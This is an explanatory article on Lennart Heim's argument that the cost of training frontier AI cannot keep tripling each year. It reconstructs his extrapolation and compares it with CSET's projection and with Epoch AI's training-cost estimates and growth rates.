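# Lennart Heim's "This can't go on(?)": how long can the cost of AI training keep rising?

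## What did Heim argue?

"This can't go on(?)" is a 2023 blog post by Lennart Heim about the cost of training artificial intelligence. Developers have trained each generation of leading AI models with far more computing power than the last, at far greater cost. Heim projected that if this trend continued, by around the mid-2030s the hardware for training one new model would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. Nobody could pay that much, so the growth has to slow before then.

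Heim works on compute governance, the study of how governments might steer AI by controlling access to computing hardware. In 2023 Heim was a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI and an adviser to Epoch (now Epoch AI), which measures trends in AI (Wiblin and Harris, 2023, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, 80,000 Hours podcast).

The post's full title is "This can't go on(?) - AI Training Compute Costs". It is sometimes dated 2021, but Heim's own reading list, *Transformative AI and Compute*, gives 2023. The claim about US output is second-hand. Meyer (2024), in the Fortune article *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, attributes it to Heim and dates it to 2023, but does not name the post. The numbered steps below reconstruct the reasoning from Heim's interviews and co-written research.

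### Counting computation

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it to improve its outputs. Researchers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 21 million billion billion operations.

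A similar term, FLOPS with a capital S, means operations per second and measures a chip's speed. Heim complained to Wiblin and Harris that newspapers confuse the two. The cost of training depends on the total number of operations rather than chip speed, since a slow chip can do the same work as a fast one if it runs for longer.

Developers want more compute because it has tended to produce better models. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law, meaning that a given percentage increase in training inputs improves performance by a fairly predictable amount. Without it, developers would have little reason to keep increasing the spending that Heim examines.

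Price-performance is the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware buys. It is a better guide than the price of a chip, because a new chip can cost more than the old one and still be much cheaper per operation. Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year. Over ten years it grows about a millionfold, compared with 32-fold for one that doubles every two years.

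### How fast compute has grown

The growth rate comes from a paper Heim co-wrote, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Sevilla, Heim and colleagues gathered 123 milestone machine learning systems published between 1952 and 2022. They chose systems that had more than 1,000 citations, mattered historically, made an important advance on earlier results or were put to notable use. Where a paper did not report its training compute, they estimated it from the model's arithmetic or from the hours its chips ran, and they expected most of these estimates to be right within a factor of about two. They counted only the final training run, which produced the released model, and left out earlier experiments and failed attempts.

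The data fell into three eras. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months. That is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so better chips could explain most of the growth. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, then arrived, and the doubling time fell to about six months. In late 2015, large companies began to release models that used 10 to 100 times more compute than expected from the existing trend. The first was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Compute for these very large models doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

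This last finding is a problem for Heim's argument, which concerns the most expensive runs. A doubling time of ten months means growth of about 2.3-fold a year, and at that pace training costs would take much longer to reach absurd levels. But the estimate rested on only 16 models, with a plausible range of about 8 to 17 months. Sevilla and colleagues thought the slowdown might be noise, and they were not confident that the very large models formed a separate group. Two years later Jaime Sevilla, the study's lead author and the director of Epoch AI, told Meyer that the six-month doubling had held since the study came out. The faster rate is therefore the better basis for the extrapolation, though it could change.

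### Why spending has to fill the gap

Hardware has improved much more slowly. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch estimated in 2022 that the price-performance of graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training, grows about 1.3-fold a year (0.12 orders of magnitude), doubling every two and a half years. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* uses this figure for its own cost estimates.

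The compute used in a training run equals the money spent on it times the compute each dollar buys. If compute grows fourfold in a year while a dollar buys only 1.3 times as much, spending has to grow about threefold (4 ÷ 1.3).

| | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 months | 4-fold | about 1,000,000-fold |
| Price-performance | 30 months | 1.3-fold | about 16-fold |
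| Spending needed to make up the difference | 7.5 months | 3-fold | about 66,000-fold |

Sevilla gave Meyer the same calculation, in which compute grows fourfold each year, efficiency improves 1.3-fold and the cost therefore roughly triples. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) likewise describes frontier companies tripling their investment in compute every year, on average, for 15 years. The exact multiple is open to dispute, and Cottier, Rahman and colleagues later put it at 2.4 in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). A lower multiple would delay the point at which the cost becomes unsustainable, but any multiple well above one eventually reaches it.

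### The argument step by step

1. The compute used to train leading models grows faster than hardware gets cheaper.
2. To stay on the trend, developers therefore have to spend exponentially more on each new model.
3. There is a limit to what any company or country will spend on one training run.
4. So the growth of training compute has to slow by the time spending reaches that limit.

The second step follows from the first by arithmetic, and the fourth follows from the other three. The claims open to dispute are therefore that hardware will not catch up and that spending has a ceiling.

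Heim had reasons not to expect better hardware to stop training costs from rising. Chip designers have made large gains by specialising, first with graphics processors and then with chips built for AI. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Heim for 80,000 Hours, put the gain from each of these moves at something like 10 to 100 times, and pointed out that designers can't keep specialising once a chip already fits the task. Heim agreed with the general picture. Chips also run faster when they work with less precise numbers, but precision can only fall so far. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that the industry needs exponentially more money to keep shrinking transistors at the old pace, and that Moore's law in its literal sense will certainly end. A surprise is still possible, but price-performance would have to improve fourfold every year, instead of 1.3-fold, to remove the need for rising budgets.

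Compute still grows after spending hits a ceiling, but only as fast as hardware improves. It then doubles about every two and a half years instead of every six months, or a little faster than that if the ceiling rises with the economy. AI progress need not slow as much as compute growth, because better algorithms get the same performance from less computation. In *AI Compute 101*, a 2023 interview for the ChinaTalk podcast, Heim told Schneider about a colleague's research, which found that better algorithms had mattered as much as added compute in image recognition.

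The comparison with a whole year's output also needs care, because GDP measures what an economy produces in one year, while hardware lasts for several years, and a country can own things worth more than its annual GDP. In principle a developer could build up such a stock of chips gradually, but if the value of the hardware triples each year, as it does on this trend, the developer has to buy two-thirds of it in the latest year alone. The mid-2030s figure works as a reductio ad absurdum. Spending cannot reach that level, so the trend must end before then.

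### How much would anyone pay?

Heim's claim about a ceiling is harder to make precise. The 2022 study by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues had already listed "budget caps" as a possible reason why compute for the very largest models had grown more slowly, alongside the global chip shortage, the difficulty of engineering such large systems and the chance that companies were keeping their biggest models secret. Its example was OpenAI, which had received $500 million of cloud computing credits from Microsoft. If that was OpenAI's whole computing budget, no single training run could cost more. A company would reach this kind of limit long before training costs became large relative to national income.

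In the ChinaTalk interview Heim considered a much higher threshold. Citing *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Heim asked whether anyone would spend 1% of US GDP on training one model, and answered, "I don't think so." When the host, Jordan Schneider, asked what would happen if the model was simply that good, Heim replied, "Maybe we'll spend one percent, maybe ten percent", but was sceptical about going beyond that. By 2024 Heim was describing a condition for such spending, telling Meyer that for a run costing 1% of GDP, "the capabilities need to be quite good."

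According to Epoch AI, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak and NASA's budget reached about 0.8% during the Apollo programme, equivalent to about $122 billion and $244 billion today. On the same scale, 1% is roughly $305 billion. The two historical figures are yearly budgets for entire government programmes, whereas Heim's 1% would pay for training one model, excluding the experiments leading up to it and the cost of running it afterwards.

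In 2023 training costs were far below such sums. Heim had estimated that PaLM, a large language model from Google, would have cost $9 million to $14 million to train at Google's own cloud rental prices. One per cent of GDP is more than 20,000 times that. Chris Miller, the historian of the chip industry who co-hosted the interview, said that $1 billion was perfectly viable for a big technology firm, and Heim accepted that a training run of that size might be coming.

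Heim's ceiling is vague, but raising it from 1% to 10% of GDP would delay the slowdown by only a little over two years, because spending that triples every year grows tenfold in that time. An error in the growth rate would change the date far more, because it compounds.

### The question mark

Heim's title closely resembles that of Holden Karnofsky's 2021 essay "This Can't Go On", which argued that the economic growth of recent centuries cannot last another ten thousand years. The resemblance looks deliberate, but this is unconfirmed. Heim's reading list omits the essay, though it recommends a different Karnofsky post from the same year.

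Heim's title has a question mark that Karnofsky's lacks, which fits the hedging in the interviews. In *AI Compute 101* Heim said flatly that exponential growth "cannot continue forever". A few months later, Heim was less sure about the six-month doubling, saying to Wiblin and Harris, "This might not continue forever, or this might continue for a long time." The extrapolation shows what would follow if nothing changed and is not a forecast. Sevilla made the same distinction when describing Epoch AI's own cost projection to Meyer as "a naive extrapolation based on historical data".

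The title's question mark mainly leaves open how valuable the models will be. Heim's ceiling on spending isn't fixed, because it depends on what the models can do. A model that could do much of the work in an economy might justify a price that seemed absurd in 2023, and if such models made the economy grow faster, 1% of GDP would grow faster too. But if training costs triple every year, the economy would also have to triple every year to keep them at a constant share of GDP. With slower growth, very capable models can delay the slowdown but can't prevent it.

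## How does the extrapolation work, and what dates does it give?

A projection like Heim's needs four numbers: what a leading training run costs now, how fast compute grows, how fast hardware gets cheaper, and the most anyone would pay.

If training compute grows by a factor of *g* a year and price-performance by a factor of *h*, the cost of a run grows by *g/h*. A run that costs *C* today will cost *C* × (*g/h*)^*t* after *t* years. Setting this equal to a spending limit *L* and taking logarithms gives the number of years until the cost reaches the limit:

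*t* = ln(*L/C*) / ln(*g/h*)

Exponential growth reaches even a very high limit quickly, because the time needed depends on the logarithm of how many times today's cost the limit is. A limit 1,000 times today's cost takes only three times as long to reach as a limit ten times today's cost.

### A worked example

This example is a reconstruction. It uses round numbers that were reasonable in 2023, and Heim's own inputs may have been different.

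If compute grows fourfold a year (doubling every six months) and price-performance grows 1.41-fold a year (doubling every two years), the cost of a leading run grows 2.83-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.41), doubling every eight months. The assumed growth in price-performance is slightly faster than Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's estimate of 1.3-fold a year. The assumed starting cost is $100 million in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said training GPT-4 cost "more than" that, according to Meyer. US GDP in 2023 was about $27 trillion, so 1% of it was about $270 billion.

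Getting from $100 million to $270 billion takes a little over 11 doublings. At one doubling every eight months, that is 7.6 years. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, training costs reach 1% of US GDP in late 2030. A further hundredfold increase takes another 4.4 years, so a single run costs as much as US GDP in early 2035. This fits Heim's reported date of around the mid-2030s, but other combinations of inputs would fit it too.

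The same numbers give a cost of about $145 billion in 2030. Epoch AI's median projection for that year, which Meyer reported, was $140 billion. Both figures extend much the same trend, so their agreement is a check on the arithmetic but little evidence that the trend will last. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* raised the possibility of trillion-dollar training runs by the end of the decade, when it judged that a frontier system might soon cost more than $1 billion. A cost that starts at $1 billion in late 2024 and triples every year reaches $1 trillion around the end of 2030. The worked example, with its lower starting cost, reaches $1 trillion in early 2032.

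### Which inputs matter most?

The table changes one part of the example at a time. Years in brackets count from March 2023.

| Change to the example | Cost growth a year | Cost reaches 1% of GDP | Cost reaches all of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83-fold | 2030 (7.6) | 2035 (12.0) |
| Starting cost of $1 billion | 2.83-fold | 2028 (5.4) | 2033 (9.8) |
| Starting cost of $10 million | 2.83-fold | 2033 (9.8) | 2037 (14.2) |
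| GDP grows 3% a year | 2.83-fold | 2031 (7.8) | 2035 (12.4) |
| Price-performance grows 1.3-fold | 3.08-fold | 2030 (7.0) | 2034 (11.1) |
| Price-performance stays constant | 4-fold | 2028 (5.7) | 2032 (9.0) |
| Cost grows 3.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 2029 (6.3) | 2033 (10.0) |
| Cost grows 2.4-fold | 2.4-fold | 2032 (9.0) | 2037 (14.3) |
| Compute doubles every ten months | 1.62-fold | 2039 (16.3) | 2048 (25.8) |

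Even if the true starting cost in 2023 was ten times higher or lower than the assumed $100 million, the dates would move by only 2.2 years. Economic growth matters even less. If GDP grows 3% a year, training costs grow 2.75-fold a year relative to GDP instead of 2.83-fold, which delays the 1% date by about three months and the other date by about four.

The dates depend on the growth rate. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI, cites two rates from Epoch AI's cost research, 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At the higher rate, costs would equal all of GDP more than four years sooner. At the ten-month doubling time that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues tentatively found for the very largest models, costs would not reach 1% of GDP until 2039.

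The cost can also be counted as the full purchase price of the hardware. This is far more than the share that one training run uses up, because a developer usually uses its chips for longer than one run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer grows 1.9-fold a year. On that trend, the leading system will cost about $200 billion in 2030, plus about $90 billion for the data center around it. The total is slightly more than 1% of the GDP figure used here. The purchase price grows more slowly than the cost in the worked example but starts much higher, so both reach 1% of GDP at about the same time.

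The growth is slower partly because training runs have been getting longer, by about 1.4-fold a year. A developer that uses its chips for longer gets more training out of the same purchase. Multiplying 1.9 by 1.4 gives about 2.7, close to the 2.83 in the example. But runs can't keep lengthening for very long either, because at this rate the largest would last 16 months by 2030, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes as longer than the optimal duration. If runs stop getting longer, developers will have to buy hardware faster to keep compute on its trend.

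### Where does a starting cost come from?

AI companies rarely say what a training run cost, so outsiders have to estimate it. For his 2022 estimate for Google's PaLM, Heim used the simplest method, multiplying the total hours the chips ran by the hourly price of renting one.

Google's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* describes a system of 6,144 TPU v4 chips, processors that Google designs for AI. Heim, citing the technical paper on PaLM, noted that 6,144 chips ran for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for 336 hours. That comes to 64 days and 8,404,992 chip-hours.

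The price per hour is less certain. Heim used $2 an hour as the rental price of a TPU v3, the previous generation of chip. At that price, 8.4 million hours would cost $16.8 million. This is only a rough check, because a v4 chip does more work in an hour than a v3, and Heim may have calculated the cost differently. Heim's written estimate was $9 million to $17 million. The upper end was $14 million in the ChinaTalk interview, and *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) gives it as $23 million, citing Heim's post on PaLM.

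Rental prices probably overstate what Google itself paid, since Google owns its chips. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* uses hardware purchase prices for this reason, and its estimates are often about ten times lower than Heim's. A tenfold difference shifts the dates in the worked example by only 2.2 years. Starting from Heim's range for PaLM in April 2022, instead of from GPT-4, would put the date for 1% of GDP in 2031 or 2032 and the date for all of GDP around 2036.

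### Pricing a much larger model

Heim also used the PaLM estimate to price a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. PaLM has 540 billion. Heim estimated the larger model's compute using DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which say that developers should increase the amount of training data in proportion to the number of parameters. The model would need about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, or 5,200 times as much as PaLM, because it would have 18.5 times as many parameters and be trained on about 280 times as much text.

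Multiplying $9–17 million by 5,200 gives $47–88 billion. Heim added that Google's PaLM system would need 912 years to do the job.

This calculation holds the price of computation constant, which leaves out two factors with opposite effects. The first is that chips get cheaper. If compute grew fourfold a year from PaLM onwards, a run of this size would arrive after about six years, in mid-2028. If price-performance doubled every two years, a dollar would by then buy about 8.5 times as much computation, and the cost of the run would fall to roughly $5.5–10 billion.

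The other is that nobody can buy this much computing at the per-unit price of a small order. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, calculates from the H100 chip's price of about $30,000 that a small buyer of these Nvidia chips got roughly 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar. A large training run also needs cooling, power supplies, fast connections between thousands of chips and specialist staff. Once AI investment is large relative to the chip industry, each additional unit of compute costs sharply more, because the supply chain can't expand quickly. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* similarly argues that going from $1 million to $100 billion would take new data centers, power plants and chip factories.

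To train Heim's hypothetical model in 64 days, as Google did with PaLM, a developer would need around 30 million chips of the same kind. CSET estimated in its 2022 report that about 35 million AI chips of all kinds reached the world's data centers each year, and thought this was probably too high. Demand this large could raise chip prices enough to cancel some or all of the savings from better chips, so the table's row with constant price-performance is less pessimistic than it looks.

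### Why did CSET get an earlier date?

The CSET report, by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, made the same kind of projection a year before Heim's post. It found that the cost of the largest training run would pass US GDP in June 2026, almost nine years earlier than in the worked example.

Lohn and Musser took their growth rate from a 2018 OpenAI study, which found that the compute used by the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. They priced the compute at Google's rental rates, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP). On this trend, the largest model by the end of 2021 would have used just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. The projection passed the $3.5 billion cost of the National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory, in October 2022 and the $13.25 billion cost of the search for the Higgs boson in May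 2023.

With growth this fast, even large errors make little difference to the dates. For example, the report puts the annual cost of the Apollo programme at 2.2% of GDP, whereas Epoch AI's figure for NASA's budget at the time is about 0.8%. Switching between these benchmarks moves the date by about five months. CSET calculated that if the trend continued, a single model would need every AI chip in every cloud data center for three years by December 2025. Even if there were ten times as many chips as CSET estimated, that point would still arrive by December 2026.

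In the reading list, Heim made two criticisms of the report: that it assumes the cost of computing stays constant, and that its doubling time is out of date. The first criticism is only partly right. Lohn and Musser assume constant prices to get the June 2026 date, but they call this a simplification and drop it in the next section. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every four years, the date moves to November 2026, and if it doubles every two years, to May 2027. They had some reason to be cautious about assuming that computing would get cheaper, since Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, offered only 5% more computation per dollar of rent than its 2017 predecessor.

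The second criticism explains most of the difference. If we keep CSET's starting cost but let costs grow 2.83-fold a year, the date when training would cost all of GDP moves from 2026 to about 2032.

The remaining two and a half years or so come from the starting cost. The trend predicted a $450 million model by the end of 2021, but no developer had trained one, and real models had already fallen behind the trend. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the trend predicted that the largest model would take 20,000 petaFLOPS-days to train, and GPT-3 had used about 3,600. Nvidia researchers estimated in 2021 that a model with a trillion parameters would take 42,000 petaFLOPS-days, which CSET priced at $19.2 million. Even if someone had released that model in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the trend.

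Lohn and Musser thought it highly unlikely that anyone would spend a sum equal to US GDP on one model. They expected the trend to break within two or three years at the latest, and suggested that the slowdown might have begun. Their 2026 date was where the trend would lead if it continued, not a forecast of what training would cost. Heim read the projection in much the same way, and told a commenter who asked about future costs that it gave an idea of the upper bounds.

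## What did Epoch AI find when it estimated the costs?

Ben Cottier of Epoch AI has led two studies of AI training costs. In January 2023, Cottier found that the cost of training notable AI systems was growing about threefold a year, the rate Heim's argument depends on. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues studied only the most compute-intensive models in more detail and found growth of 2.4-fold a year. Both studies support the claim that costs have grown exponentially. But a model's "cost" can mean several things, and Epoch AI's highest figure for GPT-4 is 20 times its lowest.

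### The 2023 study

In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Cottier estimated the training costs of 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022 by dividing each system's training compute by the amount of compute a dollar bought at the time. Price-performance data give only the operations per second that a dollar buys. To get total operations per dollar, Cottier assumed that developers keep a chip for two years and achieve 35% of its theoretical speed. The estimates cover only the hardware for the final training run, not electricity, staff or earlier experiments.

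Cottier estimated cost growth from two sources of price data. He first applied the average trend for all graphics processors to all 124 systems, which gave growth of 0.51 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. He then used the prices of the specific Nvidia chips that developers had used, which he could find for 48 systems, and got 0.44 OOM a year. A weighted mix of the two gave 0.49 OOM a year, or 3.1-fold, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56 OOM (2.3-fold to 3.6-fold).

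Costs grew more slowly among 25 "large-scale" systems released since late 2015, by only 0.2 OOM a year, or 1.6-fold. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues had tentatively found the same slowdown in training compute, but Cottier used much the same data, so this isn't independent evidence. DeepMind's Go-playing programs account for a good part of the slowdown. Cottier estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million to train in 2017, and no system in the dataset cost more for about four years. An outlier that early in the period flattens the trend line. Cottier also noted that such a gap in growth rates couldn't last long, because ordinary systems would soon cost more than the largest ones.

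Cottier then estimated when the most expensive training run would cost more than $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. The simple extrapolations start from Minerva, a Google language model that Cottier estimated cost $3.27 million to train.

| Basis of the forecast | Starting cost | Growth a year | Year the cost passes $233 billion (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend for all systems | $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 0.49 OOM | 2032 (2031–2036) |
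| Trend for large-scale systems | $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 0.2 OOM | 2047 (2035–2071) |
| Cottier's independent view | $200 million in 2025 | 0.3 OOM | 2036 (2032–2065) |
| Cottier's best guess, giving weight to other forecasts | $380 million in 2025 | 0.2 OOM | 2040 (2033–2062) |

Cottier warned that the last two rows rely partly on intuition. Cottier chose a lower growth rate partly out of doubt that anyone would spend $200 billion on a single run by 2035. The 2040 date therefore already includes a judgement about how much people will pay, so we need the 2032 date to estimate when an unbroken trend would reach a spending limit. It is close to the late-2030 date in the worked example above.

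### Which Heim estimate did Cottier mean?

The tenfold gap mentioned above is with Heim's post on PaLM, which Cottier cites as "Heim (2022)", not with "This can't go on(?)". The disagreement is about what one existing model cost and has no bearing on how fast costs grow.

In an appendix, Epoch AI compares Cottier's $3.2 million estimate for PaLM with three higher figures, and a note attributes the range of those three to Heim. The rental-price method described above gives $17 million, starting from PaLM's total compute gives $23.1 million, and using another cloud company's price for an Nvidia chip gives $9.2 million. These three methods probably explain why writers quote different upper ends for Heim's range.

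For PaLM, the gap is threefold to sevenfold rather than tenfold. Much of it comes from the profit margin in cloud prices. Google was offering 55% off to customers who rented its chips for three years, and that discount alone would cut $23.1 million to $10.4 million. Cottier also thought the study's figures were too low and, allowing for outside estimates like Heim's, guessed that true costs were about twice the estimates based on the prices of specific chips.

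### How the 2024 study chose its models

Cottier and colleagues began with 796 notable models in Epoch AI's database. They kept the 276 that had a compute estimate and came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023. From these they selected models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at release, and they analysed 41 of them.

The estimated growth rate depends on how systems are selected. In 2023, Cottier counted a system as large-scale if its compute was far enough above the general trend. In the later study, the team tested a similar rule, which excluded many early models and produced a flatter cost trend than the other rules did. Some of the slow growth that Cottier found in 2023 was therefore probably due to the selection rule.

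The figures here come from the paper's revised version of February 2025. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarised the original version, which covered 45 models. The revision barely changed the results, and the main growth rate stayed at 2.4-fold.

### From chip-hours to dollars

Because developers can reuse their chips, Cottier and colleagues count only the value that the hardware loses during a training run as a cost of that run. They calculate this amortized cost in four steps.

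1. **Price the hardware.** They take the price of a chip, multiply it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and multiply again by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so the team estimated a cost of about $5,000 each, using the likely manufacturing cost and the price of comparable Nvidia chips.
2. **Find its value when training starts.** Older chips lose value as better ones appear. The team assumes a loss of 0.14 OOM a year, which matches the rate at which price-performance improves. After one year a chip is worth 72% of its original price.
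3. **Charge the run for further depreciation.** The charge depends on the run's chip-hours.
4. **Add electricity.** This is chip-hours times power use times the price of power, with an allowance for cooling.

The formula for the third step is:

*hardware cost* ≈ *V* × (*H* / 8,760) × 0.32

Here *V* is the value of one chip at the start of training, including its share of the server and network, and *H* is the number of chip-hours. A year has 8,760 hours. The yearly depreciation rate is 0.32 (0.14 × ln 10), and treating it as constant works well for runs of a few months.

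By this method, the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, the team multiplied chip-hours by cloud rental prices for 36 models. Those estimates were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year (2.1 to 3.1). This agreement is more reassuring about the prices than about the chip-hours, because both methods use the same chip-hours.

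Google's TPU chips are a bigger source of doubt. Excluding models trained on them raises the estimated growth in costs to about threefold a year, though only 22 models remain. The cost estimates for individual models are also much less certain than the trend. For a model trained on ordinary graphics processors, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate.

The team could compare its estimates with reported costs for only two models, and a different method came closer for each. Going by Meta's training log, OPT-175B cost $1.98 million, which is closer to the cloud-price estimate of $1.5 million than to the amortized estimate of $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an openly developed language model, the team inferred a cost of about $1.2 million from the project's grant and the final run's share of the project's energy use. That is closer to the amortized estimate of just under $1 million than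 to the cloud-price estimate of $2 million.

### What the money pays for

On average, AI chips make up 44% of the amortized cost of a final training run. Other server parts account for 29%, networking for 17% and energy for 9%.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra), including experiments and the pay of researchers and engineers. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. The staff figure includes company shares, which are hard to value. Without them, it falls to 19–33%.

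Heim's extrapolation covers only hardware, so staff costs are extra. They have roughly kept pace with compute so far, though it isn't obvious that they will continue to. OpenAI listed 25 contributors to GPT-3 and 284 to GPT-4, while the hardware cost of developing the model rose from $4 million to $90 million, so the staff share of the cost changed little. Epoch AI warned against extrapolating from so few models. Even if staff and other costs doubled the total, it would reach a given spending limit only about ten months sooner if costs grew 2.4-fold a year.

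GPT-4 had the highest amortized cost in the study, at $40 million. The team extended the trend from there and projected that the largest publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already said that a developer would spend close to that amount on a single run in 2024.

### What did GPT-4 cost?

The hardware that OpenAI used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, according to Cottier and colleagues. A rough reconstruction shows how this becomes an amortized cost of $40 million. If OpenAI used Nvidia A100 chips, which the team counts as available from August 2020, and trained for three months until August 2022, the hardware would have been worth about 57% of its purchase price, or $455 million, when training began. Over the next three months it would have lost about 8% of that value, or $37 million. Adding electricity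 brings the total to roughly $40 million.

Applying the average ratio between the two methods gives a cloud-price estimate of about $80 million. Altman's figure of "more than" $100 million is higher still, but it may cover more than the final training run. If the $90 million of hardware used throughout GPT-4's development made up 47–64% of the total cost, the whole project cost roughly $140–190 million.

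The next table extends each measure from March 2023 at the growth rate the team found for it. The limits are 1% and 100% of US GDP in 2023, as in the worked example.

| Measure | GPT-4 | Growth a year | Reaches 1% of GDP | Reaches all of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | $40 million | 2.4-fold | 2033 | 2038 |
| Cloud-price estimate | about $80 million | 2.5-fold | 2032 | 2037 |
| Acquisition cost | $800 million | 2.5-fold | 2029 | 2034 |

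At these growth rates, only the acquisition cost reaches US GDP by the mid-2030s, the date Heim gave. Meyer says Heim's claim is about "the hardware cost of training", which could mean either the hardware's purchase price or the share of that price used up in training. Heim may also have used a measure that starts lower and grows faster, as the worked example does.

### Which cost should count against a spending limit?

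Which measure of cost is better depends on what limits spending. If developers stop when a model is no longer worth its price, amortized cost is better, because they can use the same chips to train the next model or serve customers. Heim's doubt that anyone would spend 1% of GDP on one training run is mostly about whether the model would be worth the price.

If the limit is how much money anyone can raise, acquisition cost matters more. Renting doesn't avoid this cost, since a cloud company must first buy all the chips. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center now costs $38 billion to build and equip. That is almost 50 times the hardware bill for GPT-4, although the $38 billion also covers the building and its power systems.

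A company's research budget is a third possibility, and final runs are only a small part of it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of this went on the final runs of models it released, and the rest on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final runs accounted for 12% of R&D computing spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

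Cottier and colleagues had assumed a much smaller gap, with total compute for a model typically 2.2 times that of its final run. Denain and Wu's figure is broader because it includes basic research and models that were never released. The broader count is the relevant one for a budget limit. A company that could afford to spend 1% of GDP on research computing, and divided it as OpenAI did in 2024, would have only 0.1% of GDP for final runs. If the cost of final runs grew 2.4-fold a year, the company would reach its limit about two and a half years earlier than if it could spend the full 1% on them, unless it moved money from experiments to the final run.

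### Projections for 2030 and 2035

Small differences in these inputs produce very different forecasts. If costs start from $40 million for GPT-4, tripling every year brings them to about $120 billion by mid-2030, while 2.4-fold annual growth brings them to about $24 billion. Epoch AI's median projection for 2030, published two months before the 2024 study, was $140 billion, which is closer to the tripling that Sevilla described. Sevilla called the projection naive, and Meyer notes that the range around it is vast. It also excludes researchers' salaries.

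*The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (Martens, 2024), a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, projects that training one model will cost $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. Martens cites Cottier and colleagues for the growth rate, and a hundredfold rise in five years does imply 2.5-fold growth a year. At that rate, the starting cost must have been around $100 million at the end of 2023. This is closer to a cloud-price estimate than to the amortized $40 million, which is the main reason the projection for 2030 is so much higher than $24 billion.

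Martens also extrapolates from GPT-4's $800 million hardware cost to $500 billion by 2030, well over 1% of US GDP. Martens misreads the hardware depreciation rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year as 140% a year, which would mean that chips lose all their value in 8.5 months. They actually lose about 28% in a year. The mistake doesn't affect the projected training costs, but it makes buying hardware look far more wasteful than it is.

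Martens doesn't expect the trend to reach $6 trillion, and estimates that productivity across advanced economies would have to grow 3% a year to sustain it even until 2030.

### Has Epoch AI changed its growth rate?

Epoch AI still publishes both of the rates compared in the previous section. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, lists training costs as growing 3.5-fold a year, while the page with its table of model costs gives 2.4-fold. The higher rate covers a shorter and more recent period, so it shows faster recent growth rather than correcting the lower rate.

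Heim's argument used annual growth of fourfold in compute and 1.3-fold in performance per dollar, which gives cost growth of 3.1-fold a year. Both inputs are higher on the dashboard. Compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the first by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year.

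Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is the newest and most expensive model in the cost table. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $500 million to train. The growth rates below compare it with earlier models in the table.

| Model | Published | Amortized cost (2023 dollars) | Average yearly growth from this model to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, a Google translation system | September 2016 | $200,000 | 2.4-fold |
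| OpenAI Five, a game-playing system | December 2019 | $4 million | 2.4-fold |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | $2 million | 2.9-fold |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | 3.0-fold |

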